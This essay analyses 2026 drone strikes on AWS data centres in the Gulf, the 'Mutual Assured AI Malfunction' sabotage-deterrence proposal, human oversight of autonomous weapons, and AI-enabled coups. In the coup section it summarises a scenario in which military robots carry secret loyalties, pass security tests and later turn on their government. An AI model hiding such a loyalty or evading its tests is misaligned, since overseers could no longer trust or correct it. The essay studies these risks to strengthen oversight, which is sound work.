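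AWS divides each cloud region into "availability zones", groups of one or more data centres, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The Emirati region has three zones, and two failed at the same time. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* lists the services that went down, including EC2, which rents out computing power, and S3, which stores files. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports outages in banking, payments and delivery apps across the region.

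Spare zones protect customers much better against accidents than against attacks, because an attacker can choose to hit two zones. If each of the three zones has a 1% chance of failing in a given month, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail in that month is only about 0.03%.

AWS first said that recovery would take at least a day, according to Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East*. Amazon had to assess whether technicians would be safe before they could start work, as 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* notes. On 30 April, AWS expected the work in the Emirates to take several more months, and its status page still listed 37 services there as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*.

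The AWS region in Bahrain fared worse. Drone activity disrupted it again on 23 March, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) cites a Financial Times source who said that another Iranian strike damaged Amazon's operations there at the start of April. AWS later said that it had lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline.

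Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that on 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS gave up trying to restore any data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones. It was still working on the other two zones. Most customers had already moved their work elsewhere, as AWS had been urging them to do since March.

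Iran has claimed other hits that nobody has confirmed. In April it said it had struck an Oracle data centre in Dubai, but the city's government denied this (Tom's Hardware, *Iran says it has struck Oracle data center in Dubai*). In July Iran's Revolutionary Guards said their cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central site in Bahrain (Altawell, 2026, *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*). Even if they had, the strike would have had little effect on customers, because Amazon's Bahrain region had been offline since April.

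### Whether the strikes affected any military system

Iran's Fars News Agency said the attack on the Bahrain site was meant to find out how such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. American forces rely on AWS. RUSI says it hosts the Maven targeting system, and Kahn notes that Claude also runs on it. But there is no public evidence that either ran in the buildings Iran hit.

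For *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare*, DefenseScoop asked AWS whether the three sites had done any work for the US government or military. A spokesperson referred the reporter to the company's public updates, and the Pentagon did not immediately respond. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told DefenseScoop that AWS keeps all classified and sensitive government work in the United States, though the Gulf sites might have held less important data from contractors.

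The BBC's sources said American forces were still using Claude against Iran in late September, so the strikes did not disable it for long. They may have caused a short interruption in March that neither Amazon nor the Pentagon wants to discuss.

RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites did military work. Cloud companies do not publish customer lists or say where each customer's programs run, and they can move those programs to another country. RUSI suggests that Iran instead attacked to frighten investors away from the Gulf, hurt American technology companies, and disrupt daily life. On this view, the strikes were mostly a message to countries that support the American military.

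The same uncertainty creates a legal problem. An army may attack a data centre that serves both soldiers and civilians only if the expected military gain outweighs the harm to civilians, which may include a bank's lost records as well as any deaths. An attacker that doesn't know what the data centre does for the enemy can hardly make that comparison.

### How Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is supposed to work

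*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

A state that had such an AI to itself might use it to locate every enemy nuclear submarine or build an impenetrable missile defence. Its rivals would then lose the ability to strike back that now protects them. A state that built a superintelligence and lost control of it would endanger everyone, including itself. Other states therefore have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds, whichever outcome they expect.

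Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each state knows that its rivals would sabotage an aggressive bid for AI dominance, so no state makes one. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers do not attack each other because the victim would destroy the attacker in return. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the AI powers are already in a MAIM standoff, because a large AI project is relatively easy to sabotage.

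The threatened actions range from spying to missile strikes. In rough order of severity, a state could:

1. spy on its rival to learn what it is building, where, and how far along it is;
2. secretly spoil a training run, for example by having an insider corrupt the data so that the finished model is disappointing;
3. shut down the data centre's cooling or power with a cyberattack;
4. destroy the data centre with drones or missiles.

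This kind of deterrence has four requirements. Rivals must be able to see the project, and its sites must be vulnerable to attack. Both sides must know roughly what would provoke an attack. And the leading state must believe that its rival would carry out the threat, and that it will be left alone if it holds back.

To keep these conditions in place, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments announce in advance how they would escalate, let others see what goes on inside their data centres, and build the centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

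A simple calculation shows how the requirements depend on one another. Let *L* be the loss a trailing state would suffer if its rival came to dominate, and *C* the cost of an attack, including any retaliation. If the rival's chance of dominance is *p* without an attack and *q* after one, attacking is worthwhile when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*.

Suppose *L* is 100, *C* is 20, and an attack would reduce the leading state's chance of success from 50% to 10%. The attack then prevents an expected loss of 40, which is more than *C*, so the threat is credible. If the leading state abandons its bid, its chance falls to 10% anyway and an attack gains nothing. Deterrence works in this example, provided the trailing state can tell that the bid is over. If it thinks the probability that the bid is over is less than 50%, an attack is still worthwhile on average, so it may attack even after the leading state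 has stopped.

### Objections to the proposal

The most basic difficulty is deciding what counts as a bid for dominance. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a company that trains a larger model may just want a better product, and the same chips would serve either purpose. Governments could agree to limit the size of training runs, but they would have to keep revising the limit because better algorithms achieve the same result with less computing. Hendrycks and colleagues class "define escalation thresholds and signal intent" as a wicked problem, one that has no purely technical solution and needs continual adjustment. Announcing the steps of escalation in advance would tell a rival what to expect after crossing a threshold, but would not by itself settle where the threshold is.

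A project might also go undetected. The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), based partly on interviews with security officials, warns that a state may find it essentially impossible to see from outside what an AI has discovered in a small data centre. It might easily detect a training run on hundreds of thousands of chips, which needs as much electricity as a city. The openness that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend would help mainly with declared sites.

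A further problem for MAIM is that the threat is most credible when AI advances abruptly, which is also when a rival has the least time to notice, decide and act. Pruet and colleagues compare gradual and sudden progress. If AI improves gradually as a country adds computing power, the trailing state loses more by attacking than by waiting. In the calculation above, *L* might then be only 10, so an attack would prevent an expected loss of 4 but cause the attacker a loss of 20. If AI suddenly gives the leader a decisive advantage, the trailing state has a much stronger reason to attack first.

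A state might have two months' warning of a gradual change but only two days' warning of a sudden one. A government with two days has hardly any time to check its intelligence and could not try the milder steps one at a time. Pruet and colleagues observe that states are less likely to strike first when they believe they have time to respond, so slower progress would make the world safer even if it made this threat less credible.

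The trailing state's attack could also start a war. A government might overlook a spoiled training run, but it would probably treat missile strikes on its territory as an act of war, however few people they killed. Even a data centre in the desert may belong to a country with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues expect some leaders to consider attacking anyway if the alternative is permanent danger to their nation's survival. That may be true, but it gives as much reason to fear a crisis over AI as to expect restraint.

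Cyberattacks look safer, but they make poor warnings. Lohn reviews 48 propositions from scholars of cyber conflict, including that states have trouble using cyberattacks to signal their intent and that the effects of cyber weapons are hard to predict. Many scholars also argue that the effects have so far been small and reversible. An attack meant only to delay a training run might look like the start of a much larger one, or it might do so little that the leader restores a saved copy of the model and carries on.

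The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on who has to act. Under mutual assured destruction, a state that does nothing is fairly safe and uses its weapons only after an attack, whereas MAIM requires the trailing state to attack first, because doing nothing may mean defeat. This is a threat of preventive war, and Hendrycks and colleagues mention a closer historical parallel. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States attacked neither country, and both became nuclear powers. A leading AI state might reasonably expect its rivals to hesitate in the same way.

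Sabotage also does less lasting damage than a nuclear war. A country can rebuild a data centre, so its leaders may decide that a bid for dominance is worth the risk of a year's delay. Deterrence would then depend on the rival's willingness to attack again after each rebuild.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as potentially stable and say that maintaining it could require care. Fear of sabotage probably makes an open race for dominance somewhat less attractive, but it is much harder to believe that the threat would reliably prevent one.

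### What the Gulf strikes show about MAIM

The strikes support the claim that large data centres are easy to damage. Their cooling units, generators and gas turbines stand in the open, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the Financial Times that destroying some of the chillers can take a site fully offline. Iran did the damage with drones, and the outage was remarkably long for a company with enormous resources for repair. A state would gain a good deal if it could delay a rival's training run by six months.

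In other respects the war was a poor test of MAIM. Iran was already under attack when it launched its drones, and there is no sign that it was trying to interrupt the training of an advanced model. The war also does not show how the United States or China would respond to an attack on its own territory in peacetime.

Iran has since tried something closer to deterrence. In late March its Revolutionary Guards named 18 companies as possible targets, and in October the speaker of its parliament threatened anyone in the region who gave money, land or energy to AI companies that helped with invasions. These threats have not worked very well so far. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that work on large AI projects in the Gulf worth more than $100 billion has generally continued, despite a sharp rise in insurance costs. It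 also quotes a consultant, Tahir Gok, who considered the Middle East one of the strongest markets for data centres at the beginning of the year but now prefers to wait and see.

Disabling one region's cloud service is also much easier than stopping a national AI programme. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips, divided equally among ten sites, and needs six more months to finish training a model on all of them. If the work can move freely between sites and an up-to-date copy of the partly trained model survives, the remaining time is six months divided by the share of chips left. The last column of the table shows how many copies of the country's existing model all the surviving chips could run instead, at eight chips a copy.

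| Sites destroyed | Time needed to finish training | Delay | Copies of the existing model it could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | none | 12,500 |
| 1 | 6.7 months | 3 weeks | 11,250 |
| 3 | 8.6 months | 2.6 months | 8,750 |
| 5 | 12 months | 6 months | 6,250 |
| 9 | 5 years | 4.5 years | 1,250 |

Iran damaged three sites on the first day, and comparable damage would delay this programme by less than three months. To delay it by years, an attacker would have to hit nearly all the sites and keep the country from rebuilding them.

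The table understates the defender's vulnerability during training. Chips exchange data constantly during a training run, and the links between sites are slower than those inside a building. Developers therefore have a reason to put as many chips as possible in one place, where a single attack can stop the whole run. Inference does not have this problem, because each copy of a model can run by itself.

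An army that needs 100 copies of a model for its planning and intelligence work needs only 800 chips. Even after losing nine of its ten sites, the country would have twelve times that number. Like an embargo on chips, sabotage is therefore more likely to deprive a rival of its next model than of the one its armed forces already use. A developer can also keep copies of a trained model in several countries, so it need not lose the model as customers in Bahrain lost data they had stored nowhere else.

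Chips that survive an attack are useful only if people can still connect to them. Gorman told DefenseScoop that few fibre routes link the Gulf to other regions, so attacks on cables could make it hard to move work out of a damaged region. Kahn counts seventeen submarine cables that pass through the Red Sea alone. Cutting enough of them might do more harm than bombing another data centre.

How quickly a government can take over chips that are doing something else also matters. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring this as "compute mobilization latency", the time between a decision to use computing for a national purpose and the moment it is available. In the example, suppose a strike destroys five sites but the government can borrow 50,000 suitable commercial chips within a month. The five surviving sites do half a month's work in that month, and the remaining five and a half months' work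 then takes five and a half months at full capacity. The delay is two weeks instead of six months.

### Restraint and the temptation to strike first

Vulnerable data centres can make the leading state cautious, but they also make attacking it more attractive. In the earlier calculation, the trailing state's threat was credible because an attack would reduce the leading state's chance of dominance from 50% to 10%. If the leading state spread out its computing so that an attack reduced this chance only to 40%, the expected benefit would be 10, half the cost of attacking. The trailing state would then have no reason to attack, but it could no longer deter the leading state.

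Governments and companies in the Gulf are trying to protect their data centres. The Emirates are considering splitting a planned five-gigawatt AI campus into a network of sites across the country, some of them underground or able to withstand a blast, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. EnterpriseAM's *UAE SMEs are borrowing again, but the conflict’s squeeze isn’t over* reports that an Oracle executive refused to say where the company would build its next data centres in the region because he did not want "any bad actors" to work it out. These precautions are sensible against drones, but if the United States and China took them too, their AI projects would be harder to see and damage, and MAIM depends on each country being able to see and damage the other's projects.

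Moving data centres underground would make an attack less tempting once the work was finished, but the period before then could be especially dangerous. A state that can disable its rival's computing today but expects to lose that ability next year has a reason to attack now. The concentration of chip plants in Taiwan creates a similar problem, except that the United States and its rivals all have some use for those plants.

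When both sides are vulnerable, each also has to worry about being hit first. Suppose two rivals have ten data centres each, and one destroys eight of the other's in a surprise attack. If the victim can respond in kind, both end up with two and neither gains anything. Such retaliation is quite likely to work, because a country that has lost its data centres normally still has its missiles. But if the victim needs the lost computing to retaliate, for example because it relies on AI to carry out cyberattacks, the attacker keeps all ten and the victim has two. Both sides would know this before a war, so in a crisis each would be under pressure to strike first.

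Armies can reduce this danger by making sure they can retaliate without their data centres. They could put the computing into the weapons, as in Russia's Molniya drones, so an enemy gains less by bombing a data centre. A more cautious army could keep the ability to call off an attack by paying for several command centres and spare communication links.

Commanders also have to decide what a weapon should do when its link fails. Suppose 200 armed drones in flight receive their operators' orders through a data centre. If they turn back when the link fails, an enemy can end the whole mission by hitting one building. If they carry on, the enemy gains nothing by hitting it, but nobody can stop the drones once the link is gone. An army that expects to lose its data centres on the first day of a war will be tempted to decide in advance that its drones should carry on. Dependence on vulnerable computing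 can therefore lead to less human control, even though under MAIM it is meant to make states more careful.

Such an instruction is particularly risky because a failed link does not prove that anyone has attacked. AWS first described the damage of 1 March as a local power problem, and only later confirmed that drones had caused it. A government could also make the opposite mistake. If states routinely sabotaged each other's computers in secret, as the second step of MAIM envisages, it might take a cooling failure caused by a broken pump for the beginning of an attack, and drones with orders to carry on would do so even though no one had attacked.

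A war can also spread to the countries that host the computing. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, warned that as armies rely more on drones, local conflicts could become regional or even global, because each side will want to hit the distant command posts and data centres that control the drones. The Emirates and Bahrain were targets in any case because they had American bases. A country that only rents out computing power might also become a target, and its government might not even know that another country was using data centres on its territory for war, since cloud companies do not reveal where their customers' work runs.

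## Whether technicians and suppliers can act as a check on automated armed forces

Technicians and suppliers could stop some military AI systems by refusing to work. Unlike an enemy who bombs a data centre, a technician who works there might care whether the weapons it supports obey the law. Under the argument from dependence, this power to refuse counts as human control. But human oversight usually requires more, because responsible people must be able to understand a system, direct it and stop it in time. American and international rules on autonomous weapons are mostly about commanders and operators, and give the people who keep the weapons running almost no role.

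### What the rules require

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. The Arms Control Association notes that neither version explains which levels are appropriate. The vagueness may help American diplomats, since the phrase has been central to their position at the United Nations, according to CNAS (2023).

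The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get an operator's input. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Most new autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before development and again before they enter service.

Two provisions concern maintenance. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment is one of the officials who must approve a weapon before it enters service. The armed services must develop "logistics support" as part of their duty to build weapons that allow for human judgment. Neither provision gives a mechanic any say in how a commander uses the weapon.

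The directive also requires protection against tampering by unauthorised people, and a technician who disabled a weapon without orders would probably count as one. In the 2012 version, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, the Pentagon listed the supply chain among the things that could make a weapon fail, treating suppliers as a possible weakness rather than a check on its commanders.

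The directive does not apply to cyberweapons or to AI that is not part of a weapon system. A language model that drafts a target list for an officer, and the data centre that runs the model, might well fall outside the directive.

Some of these details may have changed, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department in June to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The Pentagon had already revised its targeting guidance in April without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says the new text describes an expected move from systems where a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

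International rules are at a much earlier stage. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to develop an international instrument within two years (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The countries did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

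About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The talks work by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that they ended without a binding agreement. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

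These demands concern what a weapon does and whom it attacks. The conference adopted no rule that treats repair, computing power or supply as a form of human control, although negotiators could still write one by 2028.

### Why armed forces want more automation

The need to react quickly is the most persuasive reason to give machines more freedom. If a missile travelling at one kilometre a second comes into view 30 kilometres away, the crew has 30 seconds to react. If they take 20 seconds to identify it and decide what to do, the interceptor has only ten seconds to reach it, and the crew may face several missiles at once. The directive exempts many supervised defences of this kind from senior review.

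Federico Borsari, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), notes that automation also keeps people out of danger and relieves tired operators who have too much information to process. He argues that removing the operator is not necessarily a problem if the machine has the same information the operator would have had and follows the same firm rules, which it cannot override. He quotes Jovana Davidovic, who holds that the moral difference depends on what works better, not on how far the operator is from the final decision.

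On this view, people should prefer a weapon that kills fewer civilians even if nobody approved the shot. That seems right but incomplete, because an average error rate doesn't show how many errors happen at once. If 1,000 soldiers each have a 1% chance of misjudging a situation, about ten will get it wrong, but 1,000 drones with the same software may all get it wrong together. Borsari expects machines to choose targets mainly where military and civilian objects are easy to tell apart, which would reduce this danger.

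The American government also says that people will stay in charge. CADE's *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies* reports that commanders and agency heads remain responsible for obeying the law under the June memorandum. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

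This may be a fair description of most American drones today. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) draws on interviews and his time as an Army aviation officer to show that drones still need a good deal of help from pilots. But a person can be held responsible for an attack without having been able to prevent it. A commander with ten seconds to check a target is just as responsible as one with ten minutes, but much less able to notice a mistake.

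Steckler wants the military to adopt AI faster but keep proper testing and meaningful human authority over the use of force. One of his reasons is that soldiers will not make much use of systems they don't trust. He also observes that AI made American airstrikes on Iran much faster and more numerous without bringing strategic success, so speed is worth less in some wars than in missile defence.

### Being needed and being in charge

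Many of the technicians and suppliers that automated weapons depend on could disrupt a military operation by withdrawing their services, but they do not supervise how the weapons are used. Their position is similar to that of a hospital's electricity company, which could stop a surgery by cutting the power without knowing which surgery it had stopped or whether the patient was better off.

| | Do they know what the system is doing? | May they refuse? | Can they act in time? | Can others replace them? |
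|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | Knows its condition, but rarely its mission | A civilian can resign; a soldier may refuse only unlawful orders | Before a mission or at the next service | Usually, by other mechanics |
| Data-centre operator | Sees power use and faults, but seldom the content | Can resign, though the employer still has a contract | Within minutes, if the weapon needs the data centre | Usually, by colleagues or another site |
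| Chip maker | No | Can normally decline new sales | No, because existing chips keep working | Only over years |
| Commander | Yes, if the reports are accurate and there is time to read them | Must refuse clearly unlawful orders | Before launch, and afterwards if a link remains | Yes, a superior can appoint someone else |

A leading chip maker is by far the hardest of the four to replace, and it can put pressure on a government over several years. But it knows the least about any particular attack and has no way of telling at the time whether a strike is lawful.

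Mechanics work closer to the weapons than suppliers do, but they have few chances to act. If each vessel in a fleet spends three days out of every 90 in a workshop, only about 3% of the fleet will be there on the day the mechanics learn of an unlawful order. They may never learn of it, because they can't tell from a worn oil filter what a ship has been firing at.

A data-centre operator could cut the power to a military system within minutes. But the customer's data may be encrypted, so the operator may not know what the system is being used for, and the same building may serve banks and hospitals. Cutting the power would stop their work too, and might disable an air defence that was protecting a city. Refusing to support a system stops its good uses along with its bad ones when the person refusing cannot separate them.

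The commander has the most knowledge and authority, but only under favourable conditions. Once a drone without a radio link, like the one that hit Zaporizhzhia, has launched, the commander has no more control over it than the mechanic does.

An essay from the Hoover Institution recommends considering human control over a weapon's whole life, not only at the moment of use. People have the most control during political decisions and early research. Later they test the weapon and train its users to notice when something is going wrong. The essay's model is aviation, where crash investigators check logs to find out whether poor training or a faulty component was to blame.

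This gives developers, testers and trainers a part in oversight, because they know how the weapon works and can object before it enters service. The essay does not discuss mechanics, but they could contribute in the same way. A mechanic may be the first to notice that a camera is misaligned and that the drone has probably been misjudging distances for a week. Reporting the fault is useful oversight if somebody has a duty to read the report and ground the drone. The report is useful because of what the mechanic knows, even if the mechanic is easy to replace.

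### When a ruler no longer needs soldiers

Commanders or political leaders may also misuse an automated force themselves. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson discusses the paper *AI-Enabled Coups*, which he wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought. Their argument starts from the fact that anyone seizing a country needs others to occupy the buildings, arrest the opposition and carry out the new government's orders. A coup can fail if enough soldiers and officials refuse.

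Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. The leaders of an AI company could build secret loyalties into military robots. The robots would pass their security tests and later turn on the government. Or a few people could keep the most powerful AI to themselves and use it for planning, persuasion, cyberattacks and new weapons until they were strong enough to take over.

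The people who maintain the machines could in principle refuse to work, but a ruler may need very few of them. Suppose a ruler sends 50 soldiers to occupy a parliament and needs at least 40 to obey. If each has a 30% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the operation fails 92% of the time. Suppose instead that armed robots do the job, and that 5 out of 50 technicians can keep the data centre running for a day because most repairs can wait. With the same 30% chance of refusal, the ruler is almost certain to find five who will work. For the operation to fail about 90% of the time, each technician would need a 95% chance of refusing.

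Refusals are not independent in practice. Soldiers stand together facing the crowd, so a few who lower their weapons may persuade the rest. Technicians might also follow a colleague's example, but those who work in separate buildings may not know that anyone has refused, or that a coup is under way. A ruler can also choose the five in advance.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) discusses a historical case that shows what a useful refusal requires, though it involved a false alarm rather than a coup. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel whose job was to notify the leadership, declared a false alarm instead. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missiles.

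Petrov was a soldier, but his work was more like a data-centre operator's than an infantryman's. He could see the warning, he had reason to doubt it, and the report had to go through him. A mechanic who refused to service the satellites would have left the Soviet leadership without satellite warning of an attack, which is not much safer than a false alarm.

Fujimoto and Benz call Petrov's decision a kind of disobedience and ask whether military AI can leave room for it. The Pentagon's new guidance makes this a practical question. Petrov could stop the warning by not passing it on, but if an AI starts an attack and a person only monitors it, the attack goes ahead unless that person intervenes. If the AI starts an attack every 20 seconds and the monitor needs two minutes to check a target, the monitor can check one in six.

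Refusal by support workers is a more promising check after a coup than during one. Armed robots may take a capital in a day, but a ruler has to hold the country for years, during which drones need parts and cooling pumps break. A long strike by technicians could then seriously damage the regime. But the government would already control the streets, and it could threaten the strikers, pay them, or replace them with untrained workers who follow an AI's instructions.

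The US Army also plans to automate some of its support work. It has ordered new autonomous units for sustainment as well as combat, and wants to speed up the delivery of crewless resupply boats by the 2028 fiscal year, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Project Agincourt is meant to prepare a separate Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders set near-term deadlines in an internal memo two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command.

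Congress has more formal power over this command than any mechanic will. The president can create it, but its four-star commander would need Senate approval, and some of its proposed budget powers may require a new law. Senators could ask at the confirmation hearing what the command's machines would do if given an unlawful order.

The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* notes that the 2023 US directive on autonomous weapons binds only the Defense Department, so it does not cover the CIA. No government-wide policy covered the use of these weapons by police or border guards. A leader who wanted to use armed robots against the public might start with those agencies.

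Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against using AI for a coup, checks for secret loyalties, and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. The US government has adopted a similar approach to buying AI, for its own reasons. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls for rapidly adopting advanced models from multiple vendors. Using several vendors makes it harder for one company to plant a hidden loyalty in every system, but it also makes a company with honest objections easier to replace.

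The same memorandum makes it riskier for suppliers to object. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) reports that it orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A fuller version of the law firm's summary on Mondaq adds that the order applies only to companies with a repeated pattern of conduct that conflicts with the memorandum's policies, and only as far as the law permits. Still, few suppliers will want to test how many objections count as a pattern after the sanctions that followed Anthropic's refusal.

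Rules against coups need to be written into law, because a government can switch suppliers if one company trains its model to refuse unlawful orders against the public. If Congress required every military model to refuse such orders, the government would gain nothing by switching, although inspectors would still have to check that the models refuse.

### A switch that is too costly to use

Armed forces can also come to depend on AI. Once an army relies on it for defences, supplies and intelligence, switching it off can itself be dangerous. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical means to stop a system but find it harder and harder to do so because it has no workable alternative.

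Fujimoto and Benz describe how armed forces might get into this position. They apply Kulveit and colleagues' 2025 argument about "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence through many separate decisions to hand work to AI, each of which can be reasonable. A general choosing between a human team and a faster, cheaper machine will usually pick the machine, and may look irresponsible for refusing it while a rival adopts it. Over time, operations become too complicated for people to follow, and the staff who used to do the work leave.

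A simple calculation shows the effect on someone with a hand on the switch. Suppose an officer suspects that the AI directing an air-defence network is faulty. Let *q* be the probability that it is, *H* the harm a faulty system would do if it kept running, and *D* the harm from switching it off. Switching it off is worthwhile when

*q* × *H* > *D*.

If *H* is 100 and *D* is 5, the officer has enough reason to act once they are more than 5% sure of the fault. If the army has dismissed the crews who could run the defences by hand, and *D* rises to 60 as a result, the officer has to be more than 60% sure, even though the switch and the technician who would operate it work as well as before.

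In a war, the officer will rarely be that sure. Testing can miss faults that appear only under new conditions, and an enemy attack may look like a malfunction. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people can intervene before they fully understand a problem, since automatic limits can stop a system at the first warning signs. One such limit is the directive's requirement that a weapon break off an engagement it cannot finish within the intended time and area.

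Even a prompt shutdown may stop only part of the process. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between stopping a component and stopping the activity it belongs to, which may involve several systems and organisations. If an AI in a data centre has sent wrong coordinates to 20 artillery batteries, turning it off will prevent further messages but will not stop shells the batteries have already fired.

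They propose three ways to keep intervention feasible. The first is a fallback system that does not depend on the AI. In the example, a manual system that reduced *D* from 60 to 10 would let the officer act on a suspicion of just over 10%. The fallback must not share infrastructure with the AI, because a manual command post that gets its maps from the same data centre will fail when the data centre does.

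The second option is to keep people who still know how to do the work. They are expensive, since for most of the year they duplicate what a machine does faster, but they are the people most likely to notice when the machine is wrong. An analyst who has never studied a satellite image without AI will struggle to tell whether the AI has mistaken a school for a barracks. When the Pentagon phased out Claude, some Pentagon staff could still do the model's work by hand in Excel, but that may no longer be true in ten years.

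The third is to practise switching from working with AI to working without it. A unit that works without its AI for one day a month gives up about 3% of the AI's working time, but it learns how long the switch takes and which tasks nobody remembers how to do. These exercises have to happen in peacetime, because Steckler expects a major war to remove many of the obstacles that now slow the adoption of AI, and a commander under attack is unlikely to switch off a useful system for practice.

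Rival powers may have a shared interest in such exercises. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country might benefit from insisting that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons, because a fully autonomous force could be more dangerous than an enemy officer. They also warn that there is no way to verify that an advanced model won't make a catastrophic decision. A practised shutdown is easier to check, since foreign observers can watch a unit turn off its AI and keep working, as they already watch some conventional manoeuvres. The observers could not be sure that the unit would do the same in a war.

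An army could give the technician on duty written authority to halt a system that shows certain faults, enough information to recognise them, and protection from punishment if the alarm is false. The technician would then oversee the system within limits the army had set. This would help against a malfunction, but much less against a commander misusing a system that worked perfectly. A foreign supplier could hardly have the same role, because no army will tell a company abroad what its weapons are about to attack.
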